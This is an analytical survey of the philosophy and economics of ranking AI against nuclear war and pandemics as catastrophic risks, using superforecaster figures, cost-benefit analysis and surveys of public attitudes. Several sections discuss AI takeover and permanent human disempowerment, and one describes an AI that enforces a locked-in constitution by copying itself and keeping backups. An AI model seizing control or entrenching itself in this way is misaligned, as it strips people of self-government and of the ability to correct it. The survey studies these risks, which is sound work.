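Some reasons to dread extinction don't depend on adding up future lives. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by Thorstad, lists several that philosophers have given: people's projects would never be finished, every culture would end, and there would be no more art or science. Someone who sees no duty to bring happy people into existence could still accept these reasons.

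### Bostrom's rule and its premises

Bostrom turned this reasoning into Maxipok, his rule that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a hazard's rank depends only on its chance of causing such a catastrophe. A war that killed 99% of humanity would count only to the extent that it made recovery less likely.

His case rests on how many people could live in the future. In an example he calls conservative, one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives.

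Alexandrie and Eden break the argument for putting extinction first into four premises:

- Each additional good life adds the same value, whenever someone lives it.
- Most of the lives still to come lie in the far future, and they will be good.
- After any catastrophe short of extinction, the population recovers.
- Saving lives is the cheapest way to increase the long-run population, cheaper than, say, raising birth rates.

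Maxipok also covers existential catastrophes that leave survivors, so it needs one more premise, that possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Otherwise, following the rule would mean ignoring every chance to turn a mediocre future into a better one. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into these two groups.

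### How much weight the future needs

Nobody has to accept 10¹⁶ future lives to get a different ranking from a count of deaths. Give each hazard this score:

Score = D + w × p × N

Here D is the expected number of deaths in catastrophes that leave survivors, p is the probability of extinction, N is the present population, and w is the weight on extinction. If w = 1, only people alive now count, and the score is the expected number of deaths. If extinction also prevents F future lives, and each counts as much as a present one, then w = 1 + F/N.

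Parfit's judgement implies that w is far above 2. The 99% war is a loss of 0.99N, and going on to extinction adds a loss of (w − 0.99)N. The second loss is greater than the first if w is above 1.98, and Parfit thought it was very much greater.

Now take the tournament superforecasters' medians for 2100, and suppose that catastrophes with survivors kill 30% of humanity on average. The scores are:

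- Nuclear weapons: 94 million + w × 5.9 million
- AI: 42 million + w × 30.4 million

| Weight on extinction (w) | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 72 million |
| 2.1 | 107 million | 107 million |
| 10 | 153 million | 346 million |
| 100 | 686 million | 3.1 billion |

AI ranks above nuclear weapons if extinction is more than about 2.1 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive (w > 2.1). Anyone who agrees with Parfit's "very much greater" would set w well above that.

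The average death toll has a limited effect on the break-even weight. If catastrophes with survivors are equally deadly for both hazards, the break-even weight is about 7.1 times the share of humanity they kill, so it is about 3.6 if they kill half and at most about 7.1. If nuclear catastrophes killed nearly everyone while AI catastrophes with survivors killed only a tenth of humanity, AI would still rank higher with a weight above about 12. Simulations by Madhav and colleagues give 195 million expected deaths from influenza and coronavirus pandemics by 2100, and AI would need a weight of about 5 to exceed that toll.

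The break-even weight depends much more on AI's extinction figure. The top fifth of superforecasters, judged by how well they predicted other people's forecasts, put that figure at 0.088%. Using their AI figures with the whole group's nuclear figures raises the break-even weight from 2.1 to about 47. If AI's extinction probability were below the 0.074% for nuclear weapons, no weight would rank AI higher, because raising w would add more to the score for nuclear weapons than to the score for AI.

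The break-even weight also depends on the period. On the same superforecasters' medians for 2050, it is about 17. For 2030 there isn't one, because they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause extinction by then. Caring about the far future multiplies whatever lead in extinction risk a hazard already has, so it doesn't by itself put AI first.

### Later risks and a shrinking population

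Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives imply a weight of more than a million. Thorstad argues that such figures are far too high, because humanity would have to survive every century along the way for those lives to exist. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many people who cite these vast futures put the present risk at 15 to 20%.

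*High risk, low reward* works out what follows if the risk stays high. Let r be the chance of extinction in each century and v the value of a century of human life. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r)/r.

At 20% a century, that is only four centuries' worth. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand.

On this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should put great effort into surviving until Monday, but the second is almost certain to die within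 the year and may do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad shows how much this can matter using an earlier estimate of the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme, which would reduce the risk of human extinction from biological causes by 1% of its existing level. In one version of the estimate, the programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. Adding a 20% risk of extinction per century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

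The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period before the risk drops and stays low. That would restore much of the value of reducing the risk. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth ten years.

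Thorstad doubts the arguments that the danger will soon pass. He thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser is too vague to justify expecting risk to fall by several orders of magnitude. To the more formal argument that richer societies will spend more on safety and less on consumption, he answers that the main dangers come from new technology, which more safety spending may not control. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth. He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks.

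Thorstad also objects that people may not fill the available space. Fertility has fallen below the replacement level in most rich countries and many others. He cites a projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Groups with high birth rates might eventually reverse the decline, but he notes that their birth rates are falling too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size.

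Both objections imply that extinction would destroy a smaller future, whichever hazard caused it. They lower w without changing estimates of p, so they change AI's rank only if they push w below the break-even point. The table converts several of the estimates Thorstad discusses into weights.

| Assumption about the future | Expected future lives | w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives a century, 20% risk a century | 4 billion | 1.5 |
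| Fertility of 1.66, no extinction risk | 20–30 billion | 3.5–4.8 |
| 10 billion lives a century, 20% risk a century | 40 billion | 6 |
| 10 billion lives a century, 1% risk a century | 1 trillion | about 125 |
| Bostrom's billion years, no extinction risk | 10¹⁶ | about 1.3 million |

Only the top row falls below 2.1, and it assumes both a very high risk and a future population about an eighth of today's. Combining low fertility with a 20% risk would also bring the weight closer to 2.1. But it would be odd to use a 20% risk with the superforecasters' medians, because their median chance of extinction from all causes is 1% by 2100, or roughly 1.3% a century. With ten billion lives a century, that implies a weight of nearly 100. Ord puts the total risk at about one in six, but he attributes so much of it to AI that AI ranks first even at w = 1.

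Thorstad may therefore be right that reducing existential risk deserves less money than many longtermists think, but that would not move AI below nuclear war. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues for a more extreme position, that the benefits of reducing extinction risk fade quickly, as those of health programmes do. This would matter more to the ranking, because w would stay close to 1. But the benefits of preventing extinction are less likely to fade quickly than those of a health programme, because humanity cannot recover from extinction. They would do so mainly if humanity were about to die out from another cause anyway.

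### Whether survivors recover

AI's rank depends more on the premise that populations recover than on the size of the future. For a catastrophe with survivors, the formula above counts only the people killed. If the catastrophe also makes every later generation smaller, the score should include the people who are never born as a result.

Alexandrie and Eden compare the share of all future lives that a catastrophe prevents with the share of present lives that it takes. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to 0. If the population stays 10% lower permanently, the ratio is 1, as with extinction. They show that someone who cares equally about all generations should spend an extra dollar where this ratio is highest, provided that governments already divide their budgets to save the most present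 lives. Few people who work on catastrophic risks think governments come near meeting that condition.

The standard models of population don't guarantee a recovery. In the oldest, from Thomas Malthus, the supply of food and land limits population. A disaster leaves more land for each survivor, so survivors can raise more children and the population returns to its old level. But if social norms decide how many children people want, a population cut in half will have half as many children and never catch up. In a third model, family size depends on wages and wealth. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes families richer but also means parents give up more pay for time spent on children. With the parameter values Alexandrie and Eden chose, the long-run loss can be proportionally larger than the original one.

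The type of disaster also matters. In a summary of a later version of the work, Alexandrie separates disasters that kill people but spare property, as a pandemic does, from those that destroy both in equal proportion. After the second type, each survivor has as much land and machinery as before, so nothing in the economy encourages larger families. Nuclear war is closer to the second type than a pandemic is, although most farmland would remain once the soot cleared. The models therefore give some reason to rank nuclear war higher relative to pandemics than a death count would.

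They can also put it above AI. Suppose some part of the proportional loss is permanent. On the superforecasters' medians, with 30% of humanity dying in the average catastrophe with survivors, the break-even weights are:

| Part of the loss that is permanent | Weight at which AI overtakes nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| 25% | 3.4 |
| 40% | 8.7 |
| 47% or more | AI never overtakes |

If survivors recover nothing, w multiplies every death equally and drops out of the comparison. The ranking is then the same as for expected deaths, with nuclear weapons first. A longtermist who accepts these medians therefore has to argue that survivors would recover at least half of what they lost, in addition to pointing to the size of the future.

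It seems possible to argue that population would recover after a catastrophe short of extinction. Europe's population did recover from the Black Death, though food supplies limited it much more then than they do now. Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about their figures, because the results depend on patterns of childbearing staying stable for a very long time. Over thousands of years, a change in customs or technology could easily matter more than how many people a war had killed. Their models show that recovery isn't automatic, but they are much weaker evidence that it would fail.

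A catastrophe could also make people's lives worse in later centuries without reducing their number. For example, a nuclear war might destroy the democracies and leave dictatorships to shape the future. In the table, AI can no longer overtake once the permanent loss reaches about 14% of the future's value (47% of 30%), whether through fewer lives or worse ones. This assumes that AI catastrophes with survivors do the same lasting damage as nuclear ones. The damage might be much greater if the survivors still had to live with the AI system responsible. If such AI catastrophes destroyed half the future's value on average, nuclear ones would have to destroy about 30% to match.

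### Futures between worthless and best

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi challenge the premise that futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Their paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), divides the value of an action into two parts:

Gain = (Pₓ − P₀)K₀ + Pₓ(Kₓ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and 0 for wasting the resources instead. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, which is the only gain that counts under maxipok. The second part is the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe.

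In their main example, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5% worse. The future therefore has a higher expected value with separate governments (99% of its full value) than with a world government (95%). Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government, because it removes the risk of extinction.

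Maxipok could avoid such mistakes if no human action could produce a future between the two extremes. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to think so. One is that any society that is decent enough might drift towards the best possible one. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing arguments about it.

Another possibility is that value has a ceiling. They describe a society of a hundred billion free and happy people, which by ordinary standards already has a good part of the value a future could have. If that is near the limit, almost any thriving future would be nearly as good as possible. But there seems to be no limit on how bad things can get, because doubling the number of people in torment always looks much worse. Terrible futures could then differ greatly in how bad they are, so it would be worth making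 them less terrible.

The last is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, which would make any future without it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. But they point out that different groups might divide the stars among themselves, with only some putting their share to the best use. The future's total value could then fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum.

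Defenders of Maxipok have some good replies. A rule of thumb can be useful despite a counterexample, so critics need to offer another rule that gives better advice in practice. Most of the changes that could become permanent might also leave less than a tenth of the possible value, and these would count as existential catastrophes anyway. If thousands of groups, rather than a few, divided up the stars, good and bad choices might average out, and nobody could do much to change the total value. The United States, China and Russia could agree not to destroy the world far more easily than they could agree on which values should govern it. This reply concerns politics more than ethics, but it matters to anyone deciding what to work on.

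If the ranking counts lasting changes short of catastrophe, AI probably moves up. MacAskill and Assadi think some set of values or institutions is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct, and AI is one of the two main ways they think this could happen. An AI system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its goals against the original, which no human government can do. If there were a 10% chance that someone would use AI this way and make the future 5% worse, the expected loss would be 0.5% of the future's value, more than the 0.38% implied by the superforecasters' figure for AI extinction.

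Both numbers in that example are invented. Permanence may also be harder to achieve than it sounds, because an AI system that kept learning about the world might come to interpret its instructions differently. Attribution is another problem, since a dictator who used AI to stay in power could be counted as an AI hazard or a political one.

Some people think that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, even those of world wars and global dictatorships. This view would lower AI's rank. MacAskill and Assadi point out that it would justify protecting the survival of civilisation descended from humans, which is a different aim from Maxipok. AI systems that killed everyone could continue such a civilisation. Thorstad adds that digital minds might be more likely than humans to expand and fill the space available to them.

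The weight w would then differ between hazards. If the AI systems' future were as valuable as the human one it replaced, the only loss from extinction by AI would be the people alive at the time, and AI's score would stay at 72 million. Nuclear weapons would score at least 100 million at any weight of 1 or more. Few people would want to rely on this assumption, because nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences, or whether those experiences would be good.

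### Permanent disempowerment

MacAskill and Assadi imagine an AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves humans much as humans preserve giant pandas. In the formula, the loss from extinction is w × N, and the loss from a takeover that harmed nobody now alive but destroyed all later value is (w − 1) × N. The loss from the takeover is zero at w = 1 but 99% of the loss from extinction at w = 100, so anyone who ranks hazards by the lost future has to treat such a takeover as nearly as bad as extinction.

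A similar question arose during the Cold War, when people argued about whether it was "better red than dead", meaning better to live under Soviet domination than to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this choice left out the effects of a nuclear war on future generations. Counting those generations makes domination look better than extinction, since the descendants of people living under it might one day be free. Permanent disempowerment removes that hope, so by the same reasoning it can be almost as bad as extinction.

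How bad an AI takeover without extinction would be depends on what people value. If an AI kept ten billion people healthy and happy but made every important decision itself, someone who cares only about happiness might see little loss, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves would see a great loss, both for the living and for their descendants. A measure that gives the enslavement of everyone a score of zero is plainly missing something, even if forecasts are uncertain.

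Those doubts are still a good reason to keep disempowerment out of a count of deaths. "Loss of control" has no agreed threshold and could mean anything from a hostile takeover to heavy reliance on automated advice. Analysts could also easily count such outcomes for AI and forget them for other hazards, although a nuclear war could lead to a lasting tyranny too.

Guessing even a small expected harm from permanent disempowerment by AI would be enough to change the ranking. At w = 1, on the figures used above, nuclear weapons lead AI by about 28 million expected deaths, or 0.35% of humanity. A 3.5% chance of such disempowerment would close that gap if disempowerment were a tenth as bad as death for each person alive. Listing disempowerment in a separate column, with its own probability and estimate of harm, would keep the guess visible without treating the harm as zero.

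## Ranking by the interests of people alive today

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes. If only people alive today count, extinction amounts to about 8 billion deaths, so a sufficiently likely hazard can rank above extinction even if it usually leaves survivors. AI can still rank first, but probably only if its chance of causing extinction this century is at least a few per cent.

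The strictest view of this kind is presentism. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* describes it as the belief that an act can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone who exists at the time. A milder position is that future people matter, but governments should not base policy on a moral claim many of their citizens reject.

### The cost-benefit argument

Shulman and Thornley take the milder position in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They apply the method that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules.

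The method starts with what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Economists ask them, or look at what they spend on things like bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If people will pay an average of $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 people would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

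Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their main figures for the next hundred years from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 17% in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade at a constant rate. An American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

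Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each with at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, that saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using the lowest value of a statistical life:

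181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The second line discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as though all the costs came at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. The package still passes, even though the sum includes no foreign lives. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

These are cautious choices. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The result is less secure if agencies value years of life instead of lives. The benefit of the smaller reduction is then $412 billion at $100,000 a year, barely more than the cost, but $206 billion at the older American benchmark of $50,000, which is less than the cost.

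The least supported number is the reduction in risk. To make a reduction of 0.1 percentage points plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains the number but gives little reason to believe it. On their figures, the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk to achieve that reduction. If the true risk were a tenth as large, it would have to remove more than half.

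### What those inputs imply for AI

Shulman and Thornley do not rank the three hazards by expected deaths, but their inputs are enough to calculate that ranking. The table counts each catastrophe as 5 billion deaths, the minimum they use.

| Hazard | Chance they adopt, next 100 years | Expected deaths | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 500 million | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 250 million | 0.1% |
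| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 150 million | 3% |

AI ranks first in both columns, but its lead over nuclear war shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of two. Shulman and Thornley conclude that work on nuclear risk deserves higher priority under cost-benefit analysis than under longtermism.

Even the factor of two is doubtful, because the AI row counts every existential catastrophe in Ord's estimate as killing at least 5 billion people, while his estimate includes futures in which people survive but lose control of their future. If only half of the 10% involved deaths on that scale, AI and nuclear war would tie. If AI killed everyone in all of the 10%, its total would rise to 800 million. The pandemic row is probably too low, since Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that kill billions of people but allow recovery. Shulman and Thornley's own estimate of about 3% for nuclear war would put nuclear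 war level with pandemics.

Their spending plan does not follow the order of the table. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion goes to preventing pandemics, and AI and nuclear war get up to $10 billion each. Pandemic measures cost more, and the case for them is much less speculative because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance each year, lowering the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost per year.

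AI spending has no such support, but even a small reduction in risk would justify it. If lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion programme is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by about 0.0015 points. On Ord's figure, AI's risk is about 1% a decade, so the programme would need to remove about 1/700 of that risk. If AI's risk were 0.1% a century, it would need to remove about 15%. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, so lowering that chance would not by itself justify spending $10 billion. Safety research done now could still be worth the money by making AI less dangerous in later decades.

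### Whether a cost-benefit policy would satisfy longtermists

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to support cost-benefit analysis in politics, even though it gives future generations little weight. They argue that a government convinced that the loss of future generations outweighed everything else would demand enormous sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might pay scientists not to work on slightly risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Under a cost-benefit policy, people pay roughly what the protection is worth to them. American agencies have been required to do this kind of analysis for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

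A longtermist can object that caring equally about all generations doesn't require such sacrifices. Most people who think foreigners matter as much as their fellow citizens still believe in limits on what a government may take from its citizens to help people abroad. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that the world should in the long run spend about 1% of its income on protecting its future, which it could afford. But a finance ministry can use cost-benefit analysis to decide when to stop spending, which it can't do with only a general concern for the future.

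Shulman and Thornley also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures against existential risk, such as AI safety research, would already pass the cost-benefit test, and each further measure would have less risk left to remove. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. A second such measure then reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

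This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how quickly they set in. Shulman and Thornley illustrate the claim with a graph, but they call the positions on it provisional, so "almost as much" is a judgement, not a result. They also accept that a longtermist government would move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. It would also build refuges, which would save few people alive today but might allow humanity to recover. They suggest funding these with money that citizens are willing to contribute to moral causes. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

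### The cost of saving a present life

A government can fund everything that passes a cost-benefit test, but a donor has to choose the best use of limited money. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared several uses by the cost of saving one person alive today.

| Cause | Lifland's rough cost per life |
|---|---|
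| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare, converted to human lives | $450 |
| Biological risks | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bednets against malaria | $4,500 |

The AI row is based on the assumption that spending $100 million a year for thirty years would remove a hundredth of Ord's 10% risk. That would save 8 million expected lives for $3 billion. Lifland treats estimates this rough as about equal if they are within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other, so he does not think they justify strongly prioritizing extinction risks. He thinks doing so may require caring about future people.

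AI's place above nuclear war in the table is not secure. Lifland assumes that removing a hundredth of nuclear risk costs $25 billion, but his figure for biological risk implies that the same proportional cut would cost only about $2.4 billion. At that lower cost, reducing nuclear risk costs about $120 per life, which puts nuclear war ahead of AI. But his nuclear estimate also combines a 40% chance of any nuclear war with the 5 billion deaths expected from a full-scale one. Replacing the 40% with Ord's 5% for full-scale war, and keeping the $25 billion, raises the cost to $10,000 per life.

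Commenters doubted the estimate in the AI row for other reasons. Some thought the money would achieve much less than Lifland assumed. One expected returns to fall 10- to 100-fold after the first billion dollars. A 10-fold fall would raise the cost to $3,750, close to that of bednets, and a 100-fold fall would make bednets much more cost-effective.

The probability of extinction matters as much as the cost of reducing it. This table varies only that probability and keeps Lifland's assumption that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk. The last column compares AI with nuclear war (250 million expected deaths) and engineered pandemics (150 million), both calculated from Shulman and Thornley's inputs.

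| Chance of extinction from AI this century | Expected deaths | Cost per life | Rank by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord's figure, if everyone dies) | 800 million | $375 | First |
| 3% (XPT AI specialists) | 240 million | $1,250 | Just behind nuclear war |
| 1% | 80 million | $3,750 | Third |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 30 million | about $9,900 | Third |

AI ranks first on expected deaths if its probability of causing extinction is above about 3.1%. Above about 0.8%, reducing AI risk costs less per life saved than bednets. Ord's estimate is high enough to put AI first even for someone who gives no weight to future people, but the superforecasters' estimate is too low to do so on these inputs. Counting deaths in AI disasters that leave survivors would improve AI's position in every row, though nobody has a good estimate of how many there would be.

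People disagree partly about how much worse extinction would be than a very bad war. In a Twitter exchange that Lifland collected, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin put the toll of a worst-case nuclear war at one to two billion deaths, against 8 billion for extinction. On those figures, a war four to eight times as likely as extinction causes as many expected deaths. Counting future generations makes extinction far worse relative to war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked whether the danger of everyone dying wasn't a strong enough argument without counting them. That danger is enough to justify concern, but whether AI ranks first depends on how likely each catastrophe is.

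Another commenter thought Lifland had understated his case. He expected catastrophes that leave survivors to cause most deaths from catastrophes, and cited the 2008 Oxford survey, in which he thought wars short of extinction accounted for the largest share of expected deaths. The survey gave a 26% chance that all wars combined, not just nuclear ones, would kill more than a billion people but not everyone. If those wars killed over 1.5 billion people on average, they alone would cause more expected deaths than the 400 million from extinction by AI. That is quite possible, but the survey results aren't enough to confirm it.

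The same commenter argued that a ranking for one century understates nuclear war, because nuclear weapons will threaten people for as long as technological civilisation lasts, whereas humanity faces the danger of advanced AI's arrival only once. This is a reasonable point about the long run, but it matters little if only present lives count, because almost everyone now alive will be dead by the end of the century.

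### One person's chance of dying from AI

A ranking can also compare how likely each hazard is to kill one person alive today. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) estimates the chance that its pseudonymous author, a 23-year-old man in Britain, would die from AI within thirty years. He combined a published forecast of when artificial general intelligence would arrive with an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which implied a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived, and got 3.7%. British mortality tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else. No single ordinary cause accounted for more than a quarter of that, so AI was his most likely cause of death over those thirty years.

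The calculation assumes that an existential catastrophe would kill him, although Carlsmith's definition includes outcomes in which humans lose power but survive. A commenter objected to comparing a speculative number with one from mortality tables. If the AI figure could be ten times too high or too low, AI's share of his risk of early death is between about 6% and 87%.

A more damaging objection was that the mortality tables leave out nuclear war. A reader assumed a 0.39% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that a given person in Britain would die in it. Over thirty years, that person's risk of dying in a nuclear exchange would be about 5.7%, compared with 3.7% from AI. The author was surprised and added a correction, accepting that he had relied too much on estimates of *existential* risk. He found a catastrophe killing 10 to 50% of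 humanity notably more plausible than one killing everyone, and no longer wanted readers to take the post as an argument for putting AI above other global catastrophes.

His personal estimates reverse the order again. He thought the chance of catastrophe after general AI arrived was closer to 25%, which would raise his risk from AI to about 12% even with the same arrival date. A 50% chance of dying in a nuclear war is also only a guess. Still, the correction shows that reading a list of existential risks as a list of personal dangers can mislead. Ord's figure for nuclear war is a hundredth of his figure for AI, but a person can die in a nuclear war that humanity recovers from.

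### Discounting and the age of the people counted

American regulators value a future benefit less than the same benefit now. Shulman and Thornley report that they use annual discount rates between 2% and 7%, because money not spent today could earn a return and because people prefer to have good things sooner. The first reason supports comparing a safety programme with other investments. The second is much harder to defend for deaths, because at 3% a year, one death now would count as much as 19 deaths a century from now.

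Discounting lowers AI's rank if its dangers come later than those of nuclear war. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that nuclear weapons cause 1.4 times as many expected deaths as AI by 2100, if the average catastrophe that leaves survivors kills 30% of humanity. If the deaths forecast for 2022–2030, 2030–2050 and 2050–2100 fall at the middle of each period, a 3% discount rate raises this ratio to about 1.8, and a 7% rate raises it to about 2.8. Discounting makes much less difference for someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years.

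Counting only people alive now has a similar effect without any discount rate. As a commenter on Lifland's post pointed out, these people die of other causes over time, and the survivors have fewer years left to lose. An extinction in 2090 would kill billions of people, but few of them are alive today. Lifland's costs per life assume a full population of 8 billion throughout the century, so they understate the cost of saving each present-day person from a late disaster. Counting years of life can also favour AI. A commenter on *My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk* suggests that anyone who survives the arrival of advanced AI will probably live as long as they like, so a person killed by it would lose far more than an ordinary lifespan. AI's rank would then also depend on a very speculative forecast of how long survivors would live.

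Discounting doesn't settle the philosophical dispute about future generations. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that discounting future people is either unwarranted or too weak to defeat longtermism. He argues instead that we have reason to care less about people in the far future because caring about them as much as about our contemporaries would make our own lives less authentic and meaningful. This might justify giving them less weight, but it doesn't provide an annual discount rate that a regulator could use.

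### Expected deaths or tail risk

Ranking hazards by tail risk, the chance of the very worst outcomes, can miss most of the expected deaths. Suppose a new technology has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. If the technology's smaller disasters follow a power law with an exponent of 1.6, a value published for wars, it is about 40 times as likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone. Disasters of that size and above cause about 7 million expected deaths, nine times as many as extinction alone.

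This objection applies much more to nuclear weapons than to AI. Ranking the two by extinction risk leaves out deaths in catastrophes with survivors. If such catastrophes kill 30% of humanity on average, the superforecasters' median forecasts imply that they account for about 94% of the expected deaths from nuclear weapons and 58% of those from AI.

A longtermist might answer that saving a life matters more when few people are left. One reply is that, even if so, hazards should still be ranked by expected deaths. Suppose a life saved after a disaster that kills 90% of humanity is worth ten times as much as one saved today. If that disaster has a 1% chance of happening, preparing to save a life in it is worth only a tenth as much as saving a life now at the same cost. But this reply is weakest for extinction. If a life's value is inversely proportional to the number of survivors, it increases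 enormously as that number approaches zero. The reply then works only if the probability of a disaster falls quickly enough as its death toll rises, and it doesn't if AI is about as likely to kill everyone as to kill 90%.

### What people think of losing the survivors

Parfit expected most people to reject his view that losing the last survivors is worse than losing everyone else. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and Oxford University. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who put them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted people who chose the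 second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw altered versions of the question. In one version the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it made people sterile, so that participants would think less about human victims. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction. In the last, they told participants that if anyone survived, humanity would recover and then enjoy a very long future, better than today in every way. They also gave the original and last versions to a separate group who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

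| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | Original question | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 77% |
| People focused on existential risk | 86% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 95% |

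Parfit was right about how the public answers the plain question, but a brief reminder about the future more than doubled the share who agreed with him. Schubert, in a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concludes that the public's views may be relatively unstable. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This could mean careful thought favours Parfit's view, though the test measures whether people tend to check their first answer, not their moral insight.

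The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes differently. That was 17% of the British participants who saw the original question, and a third of the Oxford students. Some may have misread the question, but others may have thought extinction better than a world of grieving survivors. The study also used a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity, where Parfit used 99%, to make recovery more believable. This made his view easier to accept, since the last step to extinction killed 20% of humanity instead of 1%.

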